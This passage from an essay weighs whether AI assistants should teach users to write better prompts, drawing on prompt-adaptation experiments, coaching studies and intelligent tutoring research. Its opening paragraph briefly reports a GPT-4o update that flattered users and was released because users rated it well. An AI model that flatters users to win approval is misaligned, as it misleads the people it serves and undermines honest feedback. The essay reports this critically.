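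Finally, the reviewers who check the assistant's coaching need the authority to act on what they find, even if that means stopping a release that users like, because a developer should expect good ratings from users its assistant has changed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that before the GPT-4o update, some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Their instructions covered tone and style but didn't explicitly mention flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in its comparison tests had rated it well.

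## How much results improve when users learn to ask better

The four views differ about both values and facts, beginning with how much users could gain. If people get much better results once they learn to write better prompts, an assistant that never teaches them is failing them. If the improvement is small, taking up their time is hard to justify, let alone risking a change in what they want. Some researchers have watched people work out for themselves how to use a model, and others have taught people and then tested them. The first kind of study is much larger, but the second comes closer to what an assistant would do.

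### Old prompts on a new model

Someone who moves to a better model may get better results because the model is better, or because she changes her prompts to take advantage of it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*.

In December 2023, they gave each participant one of 15 pictures to reproduce with an image generator. Participants had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and a bonus of twice the basic pay went to those whose best image ranked in the top fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. Each person used one of three systems, chosen at random, without knowing which:

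- DALL-E 2, the older model
- DALL-E 3, with an instruction to leave the user's prompt alone
- DALL-E 3 with silent rewriting by GPT-4, which was the default for developers

The researchers generated ten images from every prompt and measured how similar they were to the target image, with identical images scoring 1. People using DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a modest improvement of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the extra words were as descriptive as the rest.

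The researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model:

| Prompts written for | Run on | Similarity compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (could easily be chance) |

Running the old prompts on the new model produced 51% of the gain, and people adapting their prompts to it produced the other 48% (the figures are rounded). Other ways of scoring the images put the share from adaptation between 45% and 56%. The adapted prompts were hardly any better on DALL-E 2, presumably because it couldn't use the extra detail.

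In the same experiment, GPT-4 silently rewrote some users' prompts, which erased 58% of the benefit of the newer model. It often added details or changed the wording, which is unhelpful to someone trying to copy a particular picture.

DALL-E 3 dates from 2023 and handled each prompt separately, whereas people can now correct an image in conversation. More importantly for this dispute, nobody coached the participants, who learned by trial and error with the target image beside their latest attempt. By the fitted trend, DALL-E 3 users improved by about 0.019 between their first and tenth prompts, slightly more than the average advantage of the newer model. But they worked on the same picture throughout, so some of that improvement came from describing that picture better, which wouldn't help them with the next one.

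Participants' second attempts show how hard it can be to teach people by telling them things. Before the task began, the researchers explained that the model would not remember earlier prompts. Many participants still wrote a second prompt that referred back to the first, and scores dipped. From the third attempt on, they mostly stopped doing this, apparently because they had learned from that one failure.

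In a second experiment in the summer of 2025, 1,857 people used the same three systems to design logos for invented organisations. People with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but this time adapting their prompts accounted for only 7% of the gain, which could be chance, and the better model accounted for the other 93%. Silently rewriting prompts did no measurable harm.

Part of this contrast may come from the scoring. According to the journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, a small language model compared the logos in nearly 21 million pairs. When people compared some of the logos, they often disagreed with one another about which was better. With so much disagreement, a small improvement from better prompts would be hard to detect.

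Still, the most natural reading is that prompts matter most when the user wants something specific that the model can't infer. Much of the tenant's letter is like that, since no model can infer from "a letter to my landlord" that her heating failed three weeks ago. The wording of the opening sentence is more like the logo, because many versions would do and the model is good at producing them. If the comparison holds, she would gain more from learning which facts to include than from learning how to word a request.

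### Skill is worth less near the ceiling

Jahani and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of how skill and technology combine. The quality of a result is

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

where θ is the capacity of the AI model and s is the user's skill, both between 0 and 1, and x is the effort she puts into prompting. More effort always helps, but by less and less, and quality never quite reaches 1. Each unit of effort costs her k, so she chooses x to make Q − kx as large as possible.

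She should stop when the quality added by a little more effort only just makes up for that effort. The extra quality per unit of effort is θs·exp(−θsx). Setting this equal to k gives exp(−θsx) = k/(θs), so she ends up with quality 1 − k/(θs) after ln(θs/k)/(θs) units of effort. Both formulas assume that θs is greater than k, since otherwise prompting isn't worth the effort.

Suppose k is 0.1, and compare a user of skill 0.5 with one of skill 1, before and after an upgrade that doubles the capacity of the AI model:

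| Capacity (θ) | Skill (s) | Effort (x) | Quality | Quality minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.67 | 0.6 | 0.233 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.22 | 0.8 | 0.478 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.22 | 0.8 | 0.478 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.670 |

The upgrade narrows the gap in quality between the two users from 0.2 to 0.1, so teaching the less skilled user to match the more skilled one would improve her results half as much as before. This supports the view that the assistant should adapt, because it suggests that waiting for a better model would provide much of the benefit of teaching. But skill also saves effort. When effort is included, the skilled user's advantage shrinks only from 0.245 to 0.192, so most of the reason to learn remains.

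The image experiment fits the prediction about gaps. According to the fitted trend, the upgrade added about 0.022 to the poorest results and 0.011 to the best. Most of this narrowing came from the model itself, and the researchers could not detect a difference in how much adaptation helped the poorest and best results.

The formula does less well on effort. An earlier version of the paper claims that people put in more effort as the AI model improves, but in the table both users put in less. The claim holds only when θs is below e·k, which is about 0.27 in this example. Above that, the user is close enough to the ceiling that she stops sooner. The skilled user would get a quality of 0.96 after the upgrade if she kept up her old effort, but she puts in less and gets 0.9.

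The paper's appendix confirms this. It gives the effect of users adjusting their effort as k/(θ²s) × [1 − ln(θs/k)], which turns negative at exactly that point. Jahani and colleagues assume that k is close to zero, which would put nearly everyone past it. In the journal version, they claim only that effort "may change".

In most cases the formula implies that adaptation lowers quality slightly, but in the picture task people wrote longer prompts and adaptation raised quality. They may have been learning. The formula holds skill fixed and lets only effort vary, but someone who has seen what DALL-E 3 can do with a detailed description knows something that a DALL-E 2 user doesn't. If people were learning, the experiment supports the coaching view better than the formula does, because a coach might teach people the same things faster than they learn them by accident.

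### What happens when someone teaches

Whether a coach can do so is a separate question, and the experiments on it are small.

*Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) tested a 45-minute lesson with 55 engineering students, few of whom had much programming experience. In the test, students saw examples of inputs and outputs, such as a list of numbers and the same list without the negative ones. They had to work out the rule and describe it well enough for a language model to write a program that followed it. The lesson taught them to state the input, the output, how to turn one into the other, and what to do in unusual cases, and gave them a template to fill in. A control group spent the same time learning to read code.

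Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points in the taught group and 1.1 in the control group. After adjustment for earlier experience and confidence, the gain from the lesson was about three-quarters of a problem out of eight. The plausible range runs from just below zero to one and a half problems (p = 0.056), narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only the taught group had practised on problems in the test's format, which may explain part of its lead.

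Confidence rose by much more. The students rated how well they could write prompts, judge a model's output and complete programming tasks with it. Their ratings rose by 35.4 points out of 100 in the taught group and 21.9 in the control group, a significant difference (p = 0.029). The control group's result is more worrying because its members had no lesson in prompting and barely improved at it, yet felt much more capable afterward.

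A prompt coach built into the product can change what people type. In *Is Your Prompt Detailed Enough?*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) added one to an image generator and tested it with 132 people. More than half had thought their prompts were already good enough, but people with the coach specified more details. Their experience of using the tool didn't improve significantly, although people without the coach said they badly wanted help. The study focused on perceptions, engagement and trust, so it doesn't show whether the more detailed prompts produced better pictures.

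A recent study of professionals found the same gap. In *Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026), 15 software developers wrote prompts for three programming tasks, spent an hour with an automated tutor, and then wrote prompts for three new tasks without it. The tutor asked questions such as what the program should do if it receives an empty list. Average prompt scores rose from 63.0 to 71.7 out of 100. Clarity, which was already high, did not change. The developers improved most at stating constraints (from 50.5 to 66.5) and at saying what should happen when something goes wrong (from 52.6 to 68.7).

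People could plausibly forget these things, as the tenant forgets the dates. But the study had no control group, so the developers may have scored higher only because the later tasks suited them better. A language model scored the prompts on the same eight qualities the tutor had coached, and nobody scored the code those prompts would have produced. A developer could raise her score by asking for error handling that the code would have included anyway.

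A better-looking prompt may not produce a better result. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) grouped programming students by how they prompted a model and found no significant difference in task performance between the groups. Only the students who wrote good prompts aimed at understanding the problem learned significantly more than the comparison group. Those who wrote good prompts aimed at debugging did not. The students chose their own style, so this is a correlation, but it casts doubt on judging a prompting coach by the prompts its users write.

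A larger trial suggests that skill matters, though it didn't test how to teach it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 university students to study how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group scored 0.56 out of 1 and the other group 0.48. Students' "AI interaction competence", their skill at writing prompts, checking the answers and refining both, predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not.

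It isn't clear how they measured that skill. They list it among the things students rated in themselves, but write elsewhere that they inferred it from behaviour. They recommend that firms give staff short training in it, though no group in the trial received any. The closest thing to training was a roadmap that told some of the beginners which topics to study and in what order. These students scored 0.45, compared with 0.38 for beginners who used ChatGPT without the roadmap, and it seemed to help the least skilled most. Both results could fairly easily be chance (p was between 0.05 and 0.10). Requiring a fourth hour of study each day made no difference. Dropouts complicate all of these comparisons, because 20 people left the group without ChatGPT and only nine left the group with it.

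In one older experiment, people who received guidance did worse on one of the tasks. In 2023, researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering. On tasks GPT-4 could do well, consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and graders rated their work about 32% higher, according to Harvard. The researchers also chose a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Among consultants without AI, 84.5% solved it, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the overview.

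GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve that case. The pattern is still worth taking seriously because it fits the earlier worry that coaching only in description could make people less inclined to question the result. The jump in confidence among the engineering students also fits that worry, though neither study tested this explanation directly.

### People with more practice

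Months of practice might improve results more, even if short lessons do little. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a million conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

Conversations with the longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Those users might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared people within the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a particular company, and the difference fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also accounted for the version of Claude, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country.

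The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the longer-standing users were also 8.7 percentage points less likely to give Claude an instruction and leave it to do the work, and more likely to refine the work over several turns. That fits the AI Fluency Index, in which people who built on earlier replies also showed more of the other good habits.

But the data don't fully support The Decoder's headline. Anthropic concedes that people who signed up early may have been more technical from the start. The comparison also leaves out everyone who tried Claude and gave up. Suppose half of all new users succeed 40% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 50%. If 30% of the less successful half and 70% of the more successful half still use Claude after six months, the average among those who remain is 54%, a rise of 4 points even though nobody has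 learned anything.

The controls can't rule this out because they account for differences between tasks and countries, but not between users. To rule it out, Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first week, which it says it will be better able to do over time.

Practice doesn't help everywhere, either. In the picture experiment, people who used generative AI more often tended to write worse prompts than people who used it a little. That is also only a correlation, and the participants had varied habits and jobs. Perhaps frequent users had learned habits that suited other tools, or were overconfident. The 4-point difference mixes practice with selection, so it is probably closer to an upper limit on what six months of ordinary use teaches people than to a fair estimate. Good coaching might still help more than ordinary use, as guidance did for the novices with the robot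 arm.

### Tips that survive a new model

A lesson is also less valuable if the next model makes it useless. In the picture experiment, old prompts worked better on the new model than on the old one, but people who reused them got only about half of the improvement. Users closed this gap by themselves within a session.

Some tips about wording still work on recent models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that urging a model to try hard improved its output in all four tasks tested. A model told it was "world-class" at the task produced a better result than one told it was "skilled" in 61.2% of comparisons. The rate was 74.4% for essays, 60.8% for grant abstracts, and about 55% for translations and technical incident reports, where the difference from half could be chance. Only 10 of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect on their own.

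So a user who learned this trick years ago has not entirely wasted her time. But it is a poor thing to teach, because a developer can add "world-class" to every request for an essay without users needing to know about it. Coaching is most useful for details only the user can supply, such as the date the tenant's heating failed.

### When a tip pays for itself

Even a good tip takes time to read and understand. Suppose a tip takes a user 2 minutes to absorb and would save her 1 minute on each later task of the same kind, but people act on such tips only 30% of the time. The tip then saves an average of 0.3 minutes per task, so she needs seven tasks to recover the 2 minutes. In general, a tip saves time overall once the number of later tasks exceeds the time it takes to absorb divided by the average time it saves per task.

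The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Average saving per later task (minutes) | Pays from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Task 7 |
| The tip takes half a minute | 0.30 | Task 2 |
| People act on it 10% of the time | 0.10 | Task 21 |
| The assistant would otherwise ask for the missing facts, so the tip saves only half a minute | 0.15 | Task 14 |
| After each task, a tenth of those using the tip forget it | 0.30 at first, then falling | Task 11 |
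| After each task, a fifth of those using the tip forget it | 0.30 at first, then falling | Never |

Forgetting limits the savings. If a fifth of the users who still remember the tip forget it after each task, the total saving approaches 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 minutes and never reaches 2. A new model that makes the tip pointless ends the savings all at once. An assistant should therefore write the letter without a lesson for someone who writes to her landlord once a year. Someone who manages forty flats and writes to tenants every day would recover the time spent on a lesson within a week or two.

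The row about asking matters most to the dispute between coaching and adaptation. A tip should be judged against what the assistant would do without it. It can help a great deal if it prevents a wrong guess, but it helps little if the assistant would have asked one good question and remembered the answer.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long the 45-minute lesson takes to save as much time as it uses. Before the lesson, students solved nearly four problems in a 15-minute test, or about one every four minutes. Solving an extra three-quarters of a problem therefore saves about 3 minutes per test, so students would recover the 45 minutes after about 15 tests, or slightly under four hours of similar work. This assumes that the estimated gain is accurate, that the skill lasts, and that speed was what held students back. At the lower end of the plausible range, students would never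 recover the time.

These calculations leave out the quality of the result, which can matter far more than a few minutes. A tip that stops the tenant from sending a letter that would make her lease harder to renew is worth reading even if she never writes another letter.

### A trial that could settle it

None of these experiments uses a current model and people's own tasks to compare a coaching assistant with one that only asks good questions. A trial that did so would need to vary clarifying questions and coaching independently, giving four groups: neither, questions only, coaching only, and both. The important comparison is between "questions only" and "both", because it would show what coaching adds when the assistant already asks clarifying questions.

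Before seeing any output, each participant would write down what she needed, such as a repair date and a landlord who is still friendly. Graders who didn't know her group would judge what she actually sent or used against that note, since a good draft can go unused. They would also count the time she spent reading tips and answering questions. Some drafts should contain planted mistakes, to test whether coaching makes users better or worse at catching them.

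After a month, the researchers would switch off the coaching and keep measuring, ideally through a change of model. Like Jahani and colleagues, they could run the coached and uncoached prompts on both the old and the new model, to distinguish skills that carry over to a new model from habits that suit one product. They would also have to keep counting people who stop using the assistant. Giving another group lessons on something else would help separate the effect of the coaching from the effect of extra attention. Penn State describes a later coaching experiment on image generators with a similar design, in which 344 people received coaching on inclusiveness, on detail or not at all.

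If half of tasks succeed without coaching and coaching adds 4 percentage points, a trial would need about 2,500 people in each group, with one task each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is far larger than a study of 15 developers or 55 students, but small for a company with millions of users.

If people who got both coaching and questions had clearly better results a month after the coaching stopped, the case for offering coaching widely would be strong. If they did no better than people whose assistant only asked questions, developers should focus on the questions. If they wrote better prompts but missed more of the planted mistakes, the coaching would have to change before anyone offered it.

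## How tutoring systems give help and withdraw it

To do well in such a trial, a coaching assistant would need to determine when a user needs a tip, how much to tell her and when to stop. Designers of teaching software have worked on these problems since the 1970s. Their programs, known as intelligent tutoring systems, take a pupil through exercises in a subject such as geometry or programming, with hints and feedback at each step.

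### Temporary help

In *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described a tutor who taught children aged three to five to build a pyramid from wooden blocks. They called her work scaffolding. She handled the parts that were too hard for a child, so that the child could concentrate on the parts they could manage.

The University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six jobs a tutor does in this way. One is pointing out the gap between what a learner produced and a good solution, as in telling the tenant that she left out the dates. The others are getting the learner interested, reducing the number of steps, keeping her on course, limiting her frustration and demonstrating the task.

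The 1976 paper is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. As Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, it was descriptive, and educators later combined it with Lev Vygotsky's idea of a "zone of proximal development", meaning what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. An earlier study by Wood and Middleton compared tutors who taught young children to assemble a puzzle. According to VanLehn (2007), children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors just showed the child the whole assembly and asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

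Later researchers defined scaffolding more strictly. *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade's work, identifies three characteristics: the help is contingent (it fits what the learner currently understands), it fades over time, and responsibility for the task passes to the learner. Most help from AI assistants doesn't meet all three criteria. A clarifying question about the tenant's heating is contingent, but an assistant will ask it just as readily the hundredth time, and she never takes over responsibility for noticing what is missing.

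### From a pupil's step to the next hint

Suppose a triangle has angles of 50° and 60°, and a pupil enters 80° for the third. A tutoring system compares her entry with the correct step and marks it wrong. It then lowers its estimate of how likely she is to know the rule about the angles of a triangle. If she asks for help, she gets a hint such as "What do the three angles add up to?" If she asks again, she learns that they add up to 180°. The last hint, which researchers call the bottom-out hint, gives the answer, 70°. Once she has entered enough correct steps, the system stops setting problems on that rule.

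*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) describes tutoring systems as working in two loops. The inner loop helps a pupil during a problem, and the outer loop responds to the finished solution and chooses the next problem. Older teaching programs had only the outer loop. In the Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs from Carnegie Mellon University that many American schools have used, pupils request hints themselves, so the program's estimate of what they know mainly affects which problems they get. Other programs gradually withdraw help within problems, for instance by showing a complete worked solution first and then leaving more and more steps blank.

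The estimate usually comes from Bayesian knowledge tracing. Corbett and Anderson (1992) described knowledge tracing for a programming tutor in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, and their *Knowledge tracing* (1994) became the standard reference. The method treats each skill as something a pupil either knows or doesn't know, and uses four probabilities:

- L, that she knows the skill now
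- T, that she learns it at any one opportunity
- G, that she gets a step right by guessing when she doesn't know the skill
- S, that she slips and gets it wrong when she does

After a correct step, the program updates L by Bayes' rule:

L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong one, it uses

L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

Either way, the program then adjusts for the chance that she learned from the step, so the new estimate is L′ + (1 − L′)T. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, an introduction to the method, only her first attempt at each step counts, and the program usually treats a request for help as a wrong answer.

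For example, a pupil might have L = 0.4, T = 0.15, G = 0.2 and S = 0.1. If she gets the step right, L′ is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and allowing for learning raises it to 0.79. If she gets it wrong, L′ is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.48) = 0.08, which learning raises to 0.22. A second correct step after the first would raise the estimate from 0.79 to 0.95, a common threshold for mastery, and the program would move on.

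Two correct steps are enough in this example only because guessing rarely works. If G were 0.4, as it might be with a multiple-choice question, she would need four. The standard version assumes that nobody forgets a skill, which is reasonable for a pupil who practises every day but not for someone who writes to her landlord once a year.

### How much help is best

A tutor has to give a pupil enough help to keep her from getting stuck, but still leave her something to work out. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven call this the assistance dilemma. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* quotes their view that it is central to the dispute between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery learning. The best amount of help depends on the aim of the lesson and on what the pupil already knows, so they don't expect either side to turn out to be right.

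As an invented example, suppose a pupil learns 3 units from solving a step alone, 2 from solving it after a hint, 1.2 from reading the answer and nothing from getting stuck. Suppose also that a hint halves her chance of getting stuck. If her probability of solving the step alone is p, she learns an average of 3p units without help and 1 + p with a hint.

| Chance of solving it alone | Learns with no help | Learns with a hint | Learns from the answer |
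|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The student should get the answer if p is below 0.2, a hint if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and no help if it is higher. But if the aim is to get the step done, she should get the answer whatever p is.

Help that a learner doesn't need can also do harm. In the 1990s, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller taught electrical trainees to read wiring diagrams. Beginners learned more from diagrams with explanations written into them, but as the trainees gained experience, they began to do better with the diagram alone. In 2003, with Paul Ayres, the researchers named this the expertise reversal effect. They argued that experts can't easily ignore the extra text, so they spend effort reading it and matching it to what they already know. A solicitor who has to read a tip about dates is in much the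 same position, and the wasted effort may matter more than her annoyance.

Fitting help closely to the learner doesn't always improve learning. In a classroom experiment by van de Pol, Volman and colleagues, teachers taught a five-lesson project on the European Union, and some were also trained in scaffolding. When teachers helped often and pupils had little time to work independently, less closely fitted help led to more effort and better results. When teachers helped less often, more closely fitted help led to better results, after a correction for effort. Pupils also appreciated support more when it was more closely fitted. An assistant that constantly interrupts with well-fitted advice could therefore be popular but teach less than one that leaves people alone for longer.

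### Clicking through to the answer

Tutoring systems also depend on pupils using the help sensibly, and many don't. Aleven and Koedinger found that students using a geometry tutor waited a long time before asking for a hint, then focused on the most specific ones. They rarely opened the program's glossary of theorems. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, reviews data in which students who asked for a hint went all the way to the last, "bottom-out" hint 82% of the time. After several errors in a row, students were more likely to guess again than to ask for a hint.

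Ryan Baker, one of Koedinger's co-authors, studied a broader habit called gaming the system, in which pupils get through a lesson by exploiting the software, for instance by entering numbers until one works. To discourage it, the researchers added a cartoon animal called Scooter to a lesson on scatterplots. Scooter looked angry when a pupil gamed, and set extra exercises on the steps the pupil had skipped. Observers saw 18% of pupils gaming with Scooter present and 33% without, a difference that was only marginally significant. Those who gamed anyway did so about as much as before.

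Scooter did not improve learning overall. But the third of pupils who got the most extra exercises caught up with the rest of the class, while pupils without Scooter who often gamed the system usually fell further behind. The angry faces made no difference to learning, and pupils who received Scooter's interventions generally disliked it.

In a year of data from middle schools, differences between lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in gaming, while differences between pupils accounted for only 16%. Bored pupils were about twice as likely to start gaming in the next three minutes. These findings fit Norman's argument about human error and suggest that a developer whose users ignore every tip should examine the tips before blaming the users.

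Clicking through to the answer can sometimes help students learn. A few seem to use the bottom-out hint as a worked example and explain the step to themselves, and students who spent longer reading that hint tended to learn more. Similarly, the tenant could learn what a repair letter needs by reading a good one, if she reads it with that in mind.

### Teaching pupils to ask for help

If pupils use a tutoring program's help badly, the program might teach them to use it better. This is the closest parallel in the tutoring literature to an AI assistant that teaches people how to use it.

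*Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) reports two studies of the Help Tutor, a program that ran inside the geometry tutor. The Help Tutor compared each student's actions with a model of good help-seeking, in which students read hints properly and ask for one when a step is unfamiliar or when they can't see how to fix an error. If students hurried or kept guessing, it suggested slowing down or asking for a hint. The first study had 58 students. The second had 67 and added classroom instruction and practice in judging their own ability. In both studies, students sought help better while the Help Tutor was running. In the second, the improvement carried over to new material during the month after the support ended.

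That is encouraging, since most coaching studies don't measure effects that late. But Koedinger and colleagues describe what appear to be the same two experiments more cautiously. The coached students learned no more geometry than those who used the ordinary tutor. On a paper test with hints available, they used the hints no better, though they gave better answers to questions about how to seek help. Even with the Help Tutor running, their first action on a new step, before any feedback, was no better than the control group's. So the coaching changed how students used that program for at least a month, but there is no sign that they benefited more from it.

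In interviews, students often agreed with the Help Tutor's advice but disliked getting it and didn't think it valuable. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* offers an explanation from economics, that people prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. A correct answer is an immediate reward, while the benefit of reading a hint carefully is distant and uncertain. The scoring made this worse because the tutor counted a hint request as an error, so a wrong guess was penalized no more than asking for a hint, and a lucky guess earned full credit.

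Koedinger and colleagues had more success when they made the good habit part of the task. In one experiment, students had to name the theorem behind each step before moving on to the next problem, and the program showed them whether they were right. They solved only about half as many problems as the control group in the same amount of time. Yet they did just as well on ordinary problems, and were better at giving reasons and at recognising when a problem didn't contain enough information to be solved. Users of assistants also find it difficult to notice missing information. Feedback seems to matter, since students mostly ignored another version's prompts to type explanations in their own words, which came without feedback.

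The researchers warn that their programs differed in too many ways to isolate the reason. Still, the results suggest that a coaching assistant would do better to build the lesson into the work than to comment on the user's habits. If the assistant asks a tenant, "What do you want your landlord to do, and by when?", the question gets her to think about her request, and her answer helps write the letter. If it tells her, "You tend to leave out the outcome you want," the comment is accurate, but she can get her letter without paying attention to it.

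### How well the tutors work

Reviews of tutoring systems report effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average test scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. An effect size of 0.66 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. The effect depends heavily on what the comparison group was doing.

VanLehn (2012) gives averages for three kinds of program, each compared with teaching the same content without a tutor. Answer-based programs respond only to the final answer, step-based programs respond to each step, and substep-based programs also ask about the reasoning behind a step. Kulik and Fletcher combined 50 evaluations that compared tutoring systems with conventional teaching. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of intelligent tutoring systems on college students' academic learning* (Cooper and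 Steenbergen-Hu, 2014) covered higher education, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) covered school mathematics. The figures for those two reviews come from Kulik and Fletcher's summary.

| Review | What it measured | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| VanLehn | Answer-based programs | Same content, no tutor | 0.31 |
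| VanLehn | Step-based programs | Same content, no tutor | 0.76 |
| VanLehn | Substep-based programs | Same content, no tutor | 0.40 |
| Kulik and Fletcher | Tutoring systems, all ages | Conventional teaching | 0.66 (median) |
| Cooper and Steenbergen-Hu | Tutoring systems, college | No instruction | 0.86 |
| Cooper and Steenbergen-Hu | Tutoring systems, college | Conventional teaching | 0.37 |
| Cooper and Steenbergen-Hu | Tutoring systems, college | Human tutors | −0.25 |
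| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper | Tutoring systems, school mathematics | Mostly ordinary lessons | About 0.05 |

Human tutors help pupils learn, but less than their reputation suggests. In 1984, Benjamin Bloom reported that tutoring raised scores by 2 standard deviations. Kulik and Fletcher point out that 1.2 of that came from requiring pupils to master each unit before starting the next, and only 0.8 from adding tutors. Across five reviews, the median effect of human tutoring was 0.40 standard deviations.

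The choice of test matters even more than the comparison group. In Kulik and Fletcher's review, the average effect was 0.73 on tests that researchers or teachers wrote locally, which usually matched what the program taught, and 0.13 on standardised tests. An effect of 0.13 moves an average pupil only to about the 55th percentile. Local tests can be fair, since standardised ones may leave out the problem-solving that a program teaches. But nearly every study of prompt coaching so far, including Prompt Coach, has used the equivalent of a local test.

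Some of the benefit also comes from the material itself. In six reports, the control group read text from the tutoring program or watched recordings of other students' sessions, and the average advantage of tutoring fell to 0.18. All six covered substep-based programs, but those did as well as step-based ones when compared with conventional teaching, so the control groups probably explain the drop. A short checklist might therefore give users much of the benefit of a coaching assistant, if they read it.

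Results also depend on the teacher. One geometry tutoring program raised scores by 0.96 standard deviations with a teacher who had used it before and lowered them by 0.23 with two who hadn't. The newcomers graded papers while pupils worked alone with the software. The experienced teacher walked round helping pupils who were stuck, which is help the tenant doesn't have at home.

### A tenant is not a pupil

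A tutor may hold back an answer because the pupil has come to learn, but the tenant has come for a finished letter. Asking the assistant to write it is like going straight to the geometry tutor's bottom-out hint every time, but for her this isn't misuse. Only users who have asked for teaching, for instance by turning on a study mode, are in the pupil's position. For everyone else, the assistance dilemma mostly disappears, because the assistant should do the task and need only decide whether to add a little teaching.

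A curriculum also defines what a tutoring system teaches and what counts as correct. The third angle is 70° for every student. Knowledge tracing needs this because its equations start from a step that is right or wrong. A missing date in a prompt is much harder to score. Suppose an assistant puts the probability that a user knows a repair letter needs dates at 0.8, and then she leaves them out. With G at 0.2 and S at 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.33 before any allowance for learning, which might justify a tip. But people also leave out things they know, for reasons such as haste or because the assistant will ask anyway. If S is 0.5, the estimate falls only to 0.71, and the better an assistant is at asking questions, the less it can infer from an omission.

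The most important difference is that an assistant, unlike a geometry tutor, can do better when its users ask for something easier. Replacing correct answers with users' ratings in the knowledge-tracing equations would therefore be a mistake. A treasurer who had come to ask only for short reports, and liked them, would seem to have mastered the skill of asking.

An assistant can therefore use only part of the tutoring loop, but that part is still useful. Suppose someone who manages forty flats often asks for repair letters without giving dates. The first time, the assistant should ask for the dates and write the letter. If she leaves them out of several more requests, it can add one line saying that repair letters need dates. After that, it can shorten its question to "Dates?" and, once she has included them unprompted a few times, say nothing. As in knowledge tracing, only her first message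 in each request should count as evidence, because a date she adds when asked shows only that she knew it, not that she would have thought to mention it.

The line about dates should be the only lesson for a while. Among the programs that Koedinger and colleagues compared, those that targeted a single habit improved learning more clearly than the Help Tutor, which commented on many. That comparison is only suggestive, but someone who manages forty flats is unlikely to want more than one lesson at a time. If she stops giving dates a year later, the assistant should first go back to asking for them, since she may have forgotten or noticed that it always asks.

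## Whether people keep their skills when the AI is taken away

Designers of tutoring systems gradually reduce the help they give so that a pupil can eventually do geometry without the program. An assistant that coaches people in prompting aims instead to help them get better work out of the assistant. Someone could improve at prompting while getting worse at the task itself.

Suppose researchers scored the repair letters of someone who manages forty flats, out of 100:

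| | At the start | After a year with a coaching assistant | After a year of writing them herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters she writes alone | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| Letters she writes with the assistant | 75 | 90 | 80 |

The top row measures her subject skill. The bottom row also depends on her assistant skill, meaning how well she gets good work from an assistant. A study that measured only the bottom row would count the coaching as a success. The top row shows dependence of 15 points, because the fair comparison is with the 70 she would have reached by practising. Comparing with the 60 she started from would give only 5.

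Some lessons, such as that a repair letter needs dates, help her with or without the assistant. Knowing that the assistant writes more firmly when she pastes in an old letter helps her only when she is using it.

Trials of language models have tested people's skill in the subject, but not their skill at using the assistant. Most participants were still learning, so the results are better evidence about skills people fail to gain than about skills they lose.

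### When the AI does the practising

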